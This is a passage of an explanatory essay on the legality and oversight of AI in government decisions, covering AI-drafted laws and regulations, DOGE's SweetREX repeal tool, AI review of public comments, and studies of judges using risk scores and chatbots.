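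The signature also has a legal purpose. The UN's model law on arbitration, which many countries have adopted, requires the arbitrator to sign the award. An award made without a human arbitrator could be hard to enforce abroad, so a company that used a machine to save money on arbitration might be unable to collect what it won.

Parties to a dispute could perhaps agree to let software alone settle it. Two construction firms that have lawyers and disagree over €20,000 can judge the risk of agreeing to this. Where the law does not recognise software as an arbitrator, the result might still bind them as a term of their contract, much as a buyer and seller may agree to use an index price.

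Consent does much less to justify an automated decision when a public authority makes it. An applicant who must choose between an automated answer today and a human one in nine months may agree to the automated one only because they have rent to pay. A regulator's decision also affects people who never consented. If a company accepted an AI's decision on its data protection fine, the customers whose data it had lost would have had no say. The company's agreement also cannot give the regulator a power it lacks under its statute.

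### Albania's AI "minister"

In all of these systems, the law attributes the decision to a human office-holder or a public body, even when a machine produces it. Albania appeared to go further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as the minister for public procurement. He promised that it would keep corruption out of public tenders. A week later, an avatar of Diella addressed parliament on a screen while the opposition protested.

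Albania's constitution allows only people who could stand for parliament to become ministers, which excludes software. So the president's decree on the new government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella, instead of appointing it to an office. Any legal authority that went with the role therefore stayed with Rama, and Diella's title gave it no power to decide.

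Later events give little support to the idea of a software minister. In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella would have 83 "children", assistants that would follow parliamentary sessions for his party's members and advise them, which is again decision support. In December a court placed the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest during an investigation into alleged tender-rigging.

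The allegations concern people, not the software, and no court has tested them yet. But they expose a weakness in the promise of an incorruptible minister. Somebody writes the tender criteria, chooses the data and maintains the system, and a person who wants to steer a contract can do it through that work. A human minister who approves a rigged tender can lose office or go to prison. If software held the office, those sanctions would apply to no one unless the law also named the people answerable for it, and those people would then hold the authority.

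A parliament with a large enough majority could change the constitution and declare a program's output binding. It would still have to specify who may alter the program, who must defend its decisions in court and who pays when those decisions are unlawful. The Australian statutes and the Austrian bill settle such questions by attributing the output to an existing office or authority, so they don't need to give a machine powers of its own.

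## Laws and regulations drafted with AI

People in a court case are entitled to have a judge consider their own circumstances. A statute, by contrast, is a general rule, and it is legally binding because a parliament voted for it, no matter who drafted it. In parliamentary systems, ministries and their lawyers write most government bills, and members often introduce amendments that lobbyists wrote for them.

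Courts are also reluctant to examine how legislators came to pass a law. In a British case from 1974, a man named Pickin alleged that the railway authorities had misled Parliament into passing an Act that deprived him of land beside a disused line. The House of Lords refused to investigate how the Act came about, which rules out a process test. German law gives legislators more protection. In July 2023 the Constitutional Court temporarily stopped the Bundestag from holding its final votes on a heating law, because the rush might have violated a member's right to take part in the deliberations. The court protected members' time to study the bill but did not check whether they used that time.

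In a parliament, members' duty to make the decision themselves can cover choosing the aims and options, understanding the text, debating it and voting. AI drafting leaves the vote with members but can weaken the other parts, because a finished draft already contains choices that members may not notice.

### A city law from a 289-character prompt

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, passed what appears to be the country's first law written entirely by AI. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had sent ChatGPT a 289-character request for a bill that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. According to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), the council approved the bill unanimously and the mayor signed it before Rosário revealed its origin. The Independent reports that he had presented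 the text unchanged to his 35 colleagues without telling them ChatGPT wrote it. He said they would not even have voted on it if they had known.

The council kept its authority to decide, since its members had a text in front of them and voted for it. Rosário chose the aim, although ChatGPT contributed suggestions as well as wording.

It is harder to say whether his colleagues had a right to know. Legislators read a text differently depending on its source, although one could argue that only the content of a bill counts. If they know the water company wrote a clause, they look for hidden advantages to the company. If they know a chatbot wrote the whole bill and the sponsor changed nothing, they know that nobody may have checked how it fits with existing law. Because Rosário did not tell his colleagues, they had one less reason to read the bill carefully.

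The experiment shows little about contested laws. To Vima's *The City That’s Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers* reports that Rosário chose a boring subject because he expected the law to pass easily. A council that easily approves free water meters might treat a 300-clause zoning plan very differently.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

On 14 April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a far more ambitious plan for AI to help write new laws and revise old ones. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office is in charge. The government wants to build a legal database and combine it with court judgments and data on public services, so that it can track how laws affect society. The AI would then suggest changes (Akin Gump, *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*, 2025). *UAE to become first country to utilise AI in writing laws* (Al Khawaldeh, 2025) describes the goal as bringing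 AI into every stage of lawmaking.

AI suggestions about which laws to change matter more than AI drafting, because they help set the aims of the law. Suppose a system finds that a licensing rule delays new restaurants by six weeks. Whether that is a defect depends on how much the country values the inspections that cause the delay, which cannot be determined from data about delays.

A final vote also offers less protection in the Emirates than in most parliamentary systems. The Federal National Council is advisory, and the rulers of the emirates appoint half of its members. The government therefore does not need an elected chamber to approve the AI drafts it commissions.

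*Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* (2025), by the Dubai firm BSA Law, presents the UAE's initiative as one in which people supervise the technology. But frequent changes to the law could make supervision difficult. If the same officials approved 400 amendments a year instead of 40, they would have a tenth of the time for each. A government white paper presented at Davos in January 2026 envisages laws that are no longer static documents, and a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* expects the rules for businesses to change more often.

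### AI tools in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies

Brazil's lower house uses AI for many tasks besides drafting. Its drafting office receives tens of thousands of requests a year, according to Apolitical's *How the Chamber of Deputies uses AI across high-volume legislative tasks*. AI tools send these requests to the right specialists, transcribe debates and group comments from the public. Another tool summarises a bill together with its amendments and related bills, a job that can take the Chamber's expert staff hours or days. OECD's *Ulysses* (2026) describes how these experts review and supplement the AI's summaries.

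One of the AI tools in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies can affect who decides on a bill. Committees can pass some bills without a vote of the full chamber, unless a tenth of the deputies ask for one. According to the OECD, AI agents support decisions about whether a bill takes this route or goes to a plenary vote, which committees consider it, and whether it is treated as urgent. A poor recommendation could mean that most deputies never vote on a controversial bill. The chamber's rules limit the options, but an official who only checks whether the suggested route is allowed may not notice that another route was allowed too.

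Easier drafting also creates more text to check. *Fluency Without Comprehension*, a study from Brazil's Senate, argues that generative AI has made it far easier to produce texts that look like bills, but has not equally increased the capacity to check whether they work and fit existing law. Checking therefore replaces writing as the bottleneck. A deputy can now produce ten plausible bills in an afternoon, but the lawyer who has to find the conflict with the tax code has no more time than before. AI can help find such conflicts, but somebody with a mandate has to decide how to resolve them.

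Italy's Chamber of Deputies is also testing tools that help draft bills and amendments, according to Taglialatela's *Le assemblee rappresentative nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*. A Chamber committee received draft guidelines for members on 30 July 2026, with adoption planned for September. The guidelines accept AI as a drafting aid but hold whoever creates the content responsible for it, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content* reports.

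### Guidelines from the Inter-Parliamentary Union

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of 183 national parliaments, published guidelines on AI in December 2024. IPU (2024) advises parliaments to start with small pilot projects and lists drafting bills and amendments among the possible uses. The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* recommends rules for disclosing the use of AI in legislative processes, which would have covered Rosário's bill. The IPU also tells parliaments to be "extremely cautious" about introducing AI into core legislative systems.

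The guidelines state that AI should augment human decision-making and not replace it, but most of the detailed advice is about human oversight. IPU's *Ethical principles* describes three models:

- With a human in the loop, a person mediates every decision the system makes.
- With a human on the loop, people can intervene during development and then monitor the system in use.
- With a human in command, people also consider its wider social, legal and ethical effects.

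A parliament's technical staff could run any of these arrangements, but none of the three models covers what members have to do before they vote. This gap is understandable because an outside body can hardly tell elected politicians how closely to read a bill. Still, even a parliament that supervised its software perfectly could pass a 900-page bill that few members understood, as parliaments did long before AI.

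### Regulators have to explain their rules

Regulators make general rules without an electoral mandate of their own, so the law usually makes them consult the public and give reasons. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, consider them and explain the final version. A court can annul the rule if the agency skips a step or reasons badly. A court can therefore annul a rule because of how the agency used AI, which is much less likely to happen to a law passed by a parliament.

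In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules that were "good enough" and told colleagues that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to draft one. He said the department should be able to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

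At a demonstration for more than 100 employees in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. He entered keywords on a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. The presenter expected staff to catch invented content, and an employee concluded that their job would be to proofread. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to check the drafts.

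The presenter also reportedly described most of the content of the preambles to the department's rules as "word salad". This was a risky view for a regulator, because an agency uses the preamble to give its reasons and answer comments, and judges read it when somebody challenges the rule.

Under the plan, officials would still choose the subject, correct the draft and issue the rule. How much of the policy they decide would depend on what they ask for. An official who studies the accident data and tells Gemini to draft a rule requiring pipeline inspections every 12 months has made the main decision, while one who types "pipeline inspections" and accepts whatever interval comes back has in practice let Gemini set the policy. When ProPublica reported on the plan, the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not published it.

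### A tool that selects rules for repeal

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, wanted AI to select the rules to eliminate as well as write the documents. The Washington Post's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* describes a July 2025 presentation about a tool that would analyse about 200,000 federal regulations. DOGE expected to eliminate roughly half of them by January 2026. According to the presentation, the tool had made "decisions" on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks.

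According to documents in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a tool called SweetREX was meant to recommend whether officials at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) should keep, delete or partly delete each rule. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and staff would make the final decision. But the instructions made elimination "the default case", and staff who disagreed had to record their objection and reasons in a spreadsheet.

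According to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), the developers also programmed SweetREX to target rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited innovation or used racial classifications. Most regulations cost somebody money, so the first criterion selects many rules regardless of what they achieve. Officials who relied on the results would see reasons to delete a rule but would have to find reasons to keep it themselves.

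It is unclear whether SweetREX led to the repeal of any rule. FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents, and HUD does not list the tool in its inventory of AI uses. Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* noted in February 2026 that the expected surge in repeals had not happened. Aida's *Ticking the Boxes* points out that DOGE had disbanded by then.

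### Reasoned decision-making

The leading American case on an agency's duty to give good reasons also concerned a repeal. In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts. It expected airbags in 60% of cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned to fit about 99% with automatic belts, most of which drivers could easily detach. The traffic safety agency decided that the requirement might do little good and dropped it.

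In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, but it had not even considered doing so. The Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and explain their choices, whether they adopt a rule or repeal one. An agency normally acts arbitrarily if it:

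- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence;
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

The Court also refused to make up for missing reasons with its own.

SweetREX could easily have led HUD into the same mistake, because it could recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting a rule, but not replacing a weak rule with a better one. An official could still have thought of a replacement, but the recommendation would not have prompted it.

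Ascher and Lewis, who work for the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argue that an agency must also explain how it chose and prompted its model and why it trusts the results. American courts already expect similar explanations when agencies use mathematical models, and one appeals court insisted that responsibility for policy stay with "the agency rather than the computer." DOGE planned 12 minutes of human review for each AI-generated proposal to remove a rule, which Ascher and Lewis think would abandon the duty to deliberate. Twelve minutes could be enough to approve deleting an outdated cross-reference, but not to decide whether to remove a rule that prohibits discrimination in mortgage assistance.

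Under *State Farm*, courts mainly review the reasons an agency gives. A capable model could write a preamble evaluating every alternative even if no official had considered any of them. A challenger would then have to argue that the statute requires people at the agency to consider the alternatives themselves. Ascher and Lewis find this reading plausible, and it supports their case better than their warnings about AI errors, which may become less relevant as models improve.

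### When AI reads the comments

Several US agencies already use AI to process public comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use a tool to classify each commenter as supporting a proposed rule, opposing it or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments by topic and sentiment.

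The volume of comments makes such help attractive. According to Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype* (2026), written for the campaign group Public Citizen, Southern California's air pollution authority received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances, and then rejected the plan.

However, an agency has to respond to an important point even if only one person raises it, and it can answer 20,000 copies of the same letter with one reply. Suppose an agency proposes a new brake valve for freight trains and receives 30,000 comments. An engineer writes that she supports the rule but that the valve freezes at minus 30 degrees. A sentiment tool puts her letter under "supports". If nobody looks further, the agency fails to consider an important aspect of the problem, as in *State Farm*.

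In *Artificial Intelligence, Modernizing Regulatory Review, and the Duty to Respond*, Nachmany imagines a more extreme case. The Environmental Protection Agency gives an AI model all the comments on a proposed rule and asks it to defend the rule against them. An official checks the replies for glaring errors, finds none and publishes them unchanged, though no one at the agency has read the comments.

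A court that examined only the published record might accept it, because it would answer the main objections. But Nachmany doubts that the agency would have truly considered the comments. He also presents the best counterargument, that an official adopted the replies by issuing the rule. The administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling, whom he quotes, responds that "the writing is the thinking" and that agencies often make their decisions during drafting, well before the head of the agency signs.

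Nachmany's example is easier to judge than it looks. The prompt told the model to defend the rule, so no comment could have changed the outcome. Cases are harder when officials let AI do part of the work but remain open to persuasion. No court has ruled on the arrangements below, but *State Farm* suggests these answers, as does the *Morgan* rule that the one who decides must hear.

| What the AI does | What officials do | Does the agency meet its duty? |
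|---|---|---|
| Groups identical comments | Read one from each group and all the others | Yes |
| Summarises the arguments | Check the summaries against the comments and decide how to respond | Probably |
| Drafts replies after officials have weighed the arguments | Correct the drafts and reconsider weak points | Probably |
| Summarises the comments and drafts replies | Skim the replies for errors | Probably not |

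Human staff have long summarised comments for their superiors, so using a summary does not in itself breach an agency's duty to consider comments. But a federal appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may violate that duty. An agency that uses AI summaries should therefore compare a sample with the original comments, looking especially for unusual arguments, which a summary can easily omit.

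DOGE's plan left little time to review public comments. According to FedScoop, DOGE estimated that SweetREX could cut the review of more than 100,000 comments from 36 hours to 2.4 hours. Even 36 hours would allow only about 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department employee said such reviews often took weeks.

Accuracy is only one purpose of the procedure. Corcoran (2023) lists three others: accountability and judicial review, democratic legitimacy, and the right to be taken seriously. AI may serve accuracy very well, for example by finding an engineer's warning among thousands of form letters. But if no official considers her argument, the agency has not taken her seriously, even if the AI's reply is correct.

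### The nearest court ruling

No American court appears to have decided whether an agency may issue a regulation that AI drafted. The closest ruling concerns grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Two DOGE employees gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants.

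On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled the cancellations unlawful. The government had argued that ChatGPT only provided context. According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), the court replied that the classifications were the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. An American agency that adopts a chatbot's reasons may therefore have to defend them, whereas the Australian tax office in *Pintarich* could disown its computer-generated letter.

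The ruling rested on free speech and equal protection. The court also held that DOGE had exceeded its statutory authority, as AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for May 8, 2026* (2026) reports. DOGE's employees would have had no power to cancel the grants even if they had read every application themselves.

People who want to challenge a regulation on similar grounds first have to find out how the agency used AI. Student Defense (2025), a legal organisation for students, sued the US Department of Education over its alleged use of AI to review and answer public comments. In June 2026 it sued again because the department had not responded to requests for records about AI in rulemaking.

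### Who controls the options

Even a careful final vote may decide less than it seems to, because someone has already chosen what to put to the vote. Suppose three equally large groups on a city council disagree about how to use an empty site.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Park | Housing | Offices |
| B | Housing | Offices | Park |
| C | Offices | Park | Housing |

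In votes between two plans, the park beats housing, housing beats offices, and offices beat the park, each time by two groups to one. If the council first votes between the park and housing, the park wins but then loses to offices. The park is the final choice if the first vote is between housing and offices, and housing is the final choice if the first vote is between offices and the park. As long as all members vote for the plan they prefer in each round, whoever sets the order chooses the result.

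Parliaments already have software that orders votes on amendments, according to Policy Circle's *Can artificial intelligence strengthen democracy?*. This is harmless if the software applies a published rule, such as voting on the most far-reaching amendment first. If it can set the order itself, it may affect the outcome without anyone intending it to. Preferences rarely form a perfect circle like the council's, but leaving out an option is an even simpler way to control a vote, because members cannot choose a plan that nobody has drafted.

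Defenders of AI drafting can reply that legislators have always depended on staff. Ministers choose between options that civil servants prepare, and most members follow their party's advice on bills outside their field. If this reliance does not make a law invalid, using AI should not either. AI could also give members more choice. An opposition member with two assistants can now produce a workable alternative to a government bill, which used to require a team of drafters.

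This reply is convincing about legal validity but less so about control. Ministries, parties and committees have different advisers, who often disagree, and a committee can ask a civil servant which options the ministry rejected. If everyone uses the same model, the same option may be missing from every draft, and nobody may know to ask about it. The people who write the prompts can also narrow the options on purpose, as DOGE did when it made deletion the default.

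A parliament can reduce this risk by requiring sponsors to disclose the instructions they gave the AI and the alternatives they considered, and by giving members enough time and drafting help to propose their own. In the United States, a court can strike down an agency's rule if the agency ignored an obvious alternative. Courts usually can't strike down a statute for that reason, so legislators have to look for missing alternatives before they vote.

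## Whether officials use the final say they hold

A duty to decide personally achieves little if judges and officials approve whatever the software recommends. Researchers have studied how people use the final say, mostly in American criminal courts and with risk scores. Predictions are easier to study than judgments because researchers can check whether a defendant turned up for the next court date but cannot easily check whether a court awarded the right damages.

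Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review studies published mainly between 2010 and 2025 and organise them around three questions:

- How well does the tool predict?
- Does it predict better than a judge?
- What changes when a judge who keeps the final decision sees the tool's prediction?

A tool that predicts better than judges can still have no effect on decisions if judges ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They did not search the literature exhaustively, so their conclusion is an expert reading of the main studies rather than a calculated average.

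### Accepting wrong advice and overriding right advice

An official with the final say can err by accepting wrong advice, which is called overreliance, or by overriding correct advice, which is called underreliance. Guarding against one error can make the other more likely. For example, a judge who approves every recommendation never overrides a correct one but also accepts every wrong one.

Automation bias leads people to rely too much on automated systems. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms of this bias. People may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a judge does not look for a letter that the AI's summary leaves out. They may also follow the system's advice despite evidence against it. For example, police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times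 as often as they actually were.

People often cannot tell good advice from bad. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The participants were not officials, and the AI had low confidence on these questions, so the figures probably overstate how often people accept wrong advice in routine work. But a court most needs a judge to notice mistakes in hard cases.

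Agreement with the AI does not prove reliance on it, because people would often have reached the same result without its advice. *From Text to Trust* (2025), which tested people on predicting incomes and reoffending, therefore included a group that worked without AI advice. The study used how often this group's answers matched the AI's mistakes as the baseline for overreliance. Few studies of real courts have such a comparison.

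### Predictions by tools and by judges

Most risk scores predict moderately well. Researchers often measure this with the AUC, the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 in a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. Such tools rank roughly two out of three pairs correctly, which is useful but leaves many errors for a judge to correct.

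Comparing tools with judges is harder, because nobody knows whether the defendants a judge detained would have missed a court date or committed another crime if released before trial. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem in 2018 by studying New York cases, which went to stricter or more lenient judges more or less at random. They found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In their simulation, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduced detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

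Other tools do worse than the judges they are meant to help, so whether a judge should defer to an algorithm depends on which one it is. A 2025 analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American pretrial score, would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than judges' own decisions did.

Judges also disagree with one another. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In matched similar cases, the magistrates agreed with their own earlier rulings 76% of the time but with each other only about 55% of the time. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. A human decision there therefore depends heavily on which magistrate is on duty.

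The same study contains some of the best evidence for keeping a person involved. Simple formulas could reproduce most of the magistrates' decisions, but depending on the magistrate, 2% to 33% of cases fitted none of them. The researchers read the records of a sample of these cases, and every one involved an error in the data, charges outside the county that the dataset lacked, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but no database recorded. A program that used only the database would have missed all of this.

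### Earlier studies of risk scores

The best-known field studies concern simple statistical formulas and predate the use of language models in courts, but they are still the most detailed record of what judges do with a recommendation they can reject.

Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million criminal cases there. She found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that they gradually returned to their old habits. Alex Albright later found that Kentucky judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with similar scores.

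Virginia introduced a scoring tool for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after the change and found that judges often departed from the tool's recommendations, and that its influence declined over time. Judges tended to be more lenient than the tool with some groups, including young defendants, but gave Black defendants longer sentences. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, fewer people went to prison and slightly more reoffended.

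The leniency towards young people shows that an override is not always a mistake. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but many judges also see it as a reason for mercy. Giving a 19-year-old a second chance may therefore be the right sentence even if the judge misjudged the risk. No similar reason justifies the longer sentences for Black defendants.

The first randomised trial in real courts took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score in randomly chosen cases and followed its recommendation in 70% of them. Their decisions were no more accurate than in the cases without it. They were about as likely to be too harsh on defendants who would not have reoffended, or too lenient with those who did.

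A 70% agreement rate between judges and a tool may be mostly coincidence rather than deference. Suppose judges release 80% of defendants and a tool independently recommends release for 80%. The decision and the recommendation will both be release in 64% of cases and both be detention in 4%, so they will match 68% of the time even if no judge looks at the tool.

Experiments with officials outside the courts also found less deference than many expected. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three studies in the Netherlands, published in 2023, in which participants made a hypothetical decision with advice from an algorithm or a human expert. The first two studies sampled 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third sampled 1,345 civil servants. None found that participants followed an algorithm more readily than a human. In the second study, participants were more likely to follow advice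 that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit checks had just made them wary.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance among judges. This is a fair reading of the research on risk scores, but that research is weak evidence about drafting tools. A judge who ignores a risk score still has to hear the lawyers, choose a sentence and write the reasons. If the AI has already written the judgment, rejecting its advice means doing that work again, so disagreeing takes far more effort.

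### When overrides add errors

A conscientious judge can make a good system less accurate. In an invented example, an AI system recommends outcomes in 1,000 cases where the law fixes the answer, and gets 50 wrong. The judge examines every case and changes 70 outcomes.

| | AI was right (950 cases) | AI was wrong (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge follows the AI | 910 correct decisions | 20 errors |
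| Judge overrides the AI | 40 errors | 30 correct decisions |

The judge has caught 30 of the AI's 50 mistakes (60%) but has also wrongly overturned 40 of its 950 correct recommendations (about 4%). That leaves 60 errors instead of 50, so accuracy has fallen from 95% to 94% even though the judge has kept full decision authority.

It is harder for judges to improve on a more accurate AI tool. With the same rates of good and bad overrides, a judge would reduce a tool's errors from 200 to about 114, but would increase a better tool's errors from 10 to about 46. To avoid adding errors, judges would have to overrule better tools less often and choose those cases more carefully.

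The override rate alone is very weak evidence of how well a judge corrects mistakes. Another judge who changed 70 outcomes could have corrected all 50 mistakes and added 20, leaving 20 errors. A third could have changed 70 correct outcomes and corrected nothing, leaving 120 errors. A court that demands more overrides as proof of independence may get judges who, like the third, replace correct outcomes with wrong ones.

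The comparison so far is with the AI alone. If judges without AI would have made 100 errors, 60 errors is still a clear improvement. The example also counts every error equally, although wrongly jailing someone is usually worse than wrongly sending a reminder. The example applies only to bound decisions, because discretionary ones have no list of correct answers to check overrides against.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 American bail judges and found that some of them made better decisions by overriding an algorithm's recommendations than they would have by following them. These judges paid attention to informative details such as aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The judges whose overrides did not improve on the algorithm were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before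 trial.

### Judges with a chatbot in Pakistan

The largest experiment with judges and a language model took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built a chatbot called JudgeGPT (not to be confused with the comparative study of that title) on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of Pakistani laws and rulings. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups:

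- 1,197 judges received the chatbot and training in how to use it for judicial work;
- 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology;
- 182 received only the general course.

Judges given tool-specific training used the tool far more as a result, submitting about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who took the general course. Districts with more of the specially trained judges also resolved more cases. In a district where about 20% of judges had this training, the increase was roughly 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%.

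Faster work did not visibly reduce quality. The rate of appeals did not rise. In blind comparisons of two opinions by the same judge, another AI model chose the later opinion in 59% of pairs for the trained group and 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's choice about 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other.

These results are encouraging, but they measure output, not whether the judges thought independently. Parties might not appeal a wrong judgment because they lack money or do not notice the error. It will also take years to learn how many of the judgments higher courts reverse. The judges volunteered, so they may have been keener or more careful than their colleagues.

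The chat logs come closer to showing who decided. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a law. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work, for example by asking what the right decision was, or by requesting reasoning or an order with little guidance.

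That last fifth of prompts shows that judges with the final say sometimes ask a machine for the core of the decision, even after training that told them to verify its answers. It is not the share of cases that AI decided, because one case can produce many prompts and a judge may ask for a proposed ruling and then reject it. The experiment did not measure how often judges adopted a wrong answer, which is the figure most needed to assess whether their control was real.

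There is less evidence on other officials. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to American food benefits, cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate. In practice, though, caseworkers have to know when the chatbot is wrong.

### Language models in the judge's place

Other researchers have tested models without a judge. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's ruling was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, the reverse of the result for the human judges. Prompting the model to behave more like a human judge did not work.

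In a later experiment, human judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

Whether this makes the models better depends on the task. When a rule determines which law applies, the parties mostly want consistency. In the war crimes case, a judge who overrode the model out of sympathy would be wrong on a strict view of law but exercising proper judgment on a more flexible one. Posner notes that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asks whether anyone would want them as judges.

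*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that all the models it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The study suggests that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately, but closeness to the average is a weak test of accuracy. If three judges choose 10, 14 and 18 months, a program that always answers "14" matches their average without reading the file. The study is better evidence that models reduce how much a sentence depends on which judge hears the case.

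Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, looked for a safeguard that does not depend on an alert judge. They asked seven language models to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly, and compared the predicted outcomes and reasons with the Court's own. The newest models did impressively well unaided, and even better when a search system supplied the Court's legal doctrine. However, the test used only 13 cases, and the real decisions may have been in some newer models' training data. Engel and colleagues also worry that lawyers will write their submissions to steer a court's AI. A judge who reads only the AI's summary could hardly detect this.

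### Two withdrawn opinions

Two American cases show what can happen when a judge is responsible for a final check but does not carry it out. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in a shareholder lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misdescribed rulings. The same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The original order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that the law did not contain.

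The judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, published in October 2025. In New Jersey, an intern had used ChatGPT against the judge's rules. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help write a draft. Both judges said the text had been released before the usual review.

In both cases the judge's name gave the document legal force although nobody had checked it properly. The clearer failure is in human oversight, because these cases, like the Quebec arbitration, do not prove that AI chose the outcomes. Junior staff had used the AI, so a judge may not have known there was machine-written text to check.

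Wingate responded by having a second law clerk review every draft and by requiring copies of all cited cases. These measures should catch invented rulings, but they cannot show whether the judge has weighed the arguments.

Two cases also reveal nothing about how common the problem is, since only obvious errors brought them to light.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green thinks policymakers should expect failures like these. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can do what the policies require.

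He argues that the evidence suggests people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so their overrides often make decisions worse. Governments still point to the human reviewer as a reason to trust the system. Oversight rules, he concludes, create a false sense of security and help governments adopt tools that they would otherwise have to defend on their merits.

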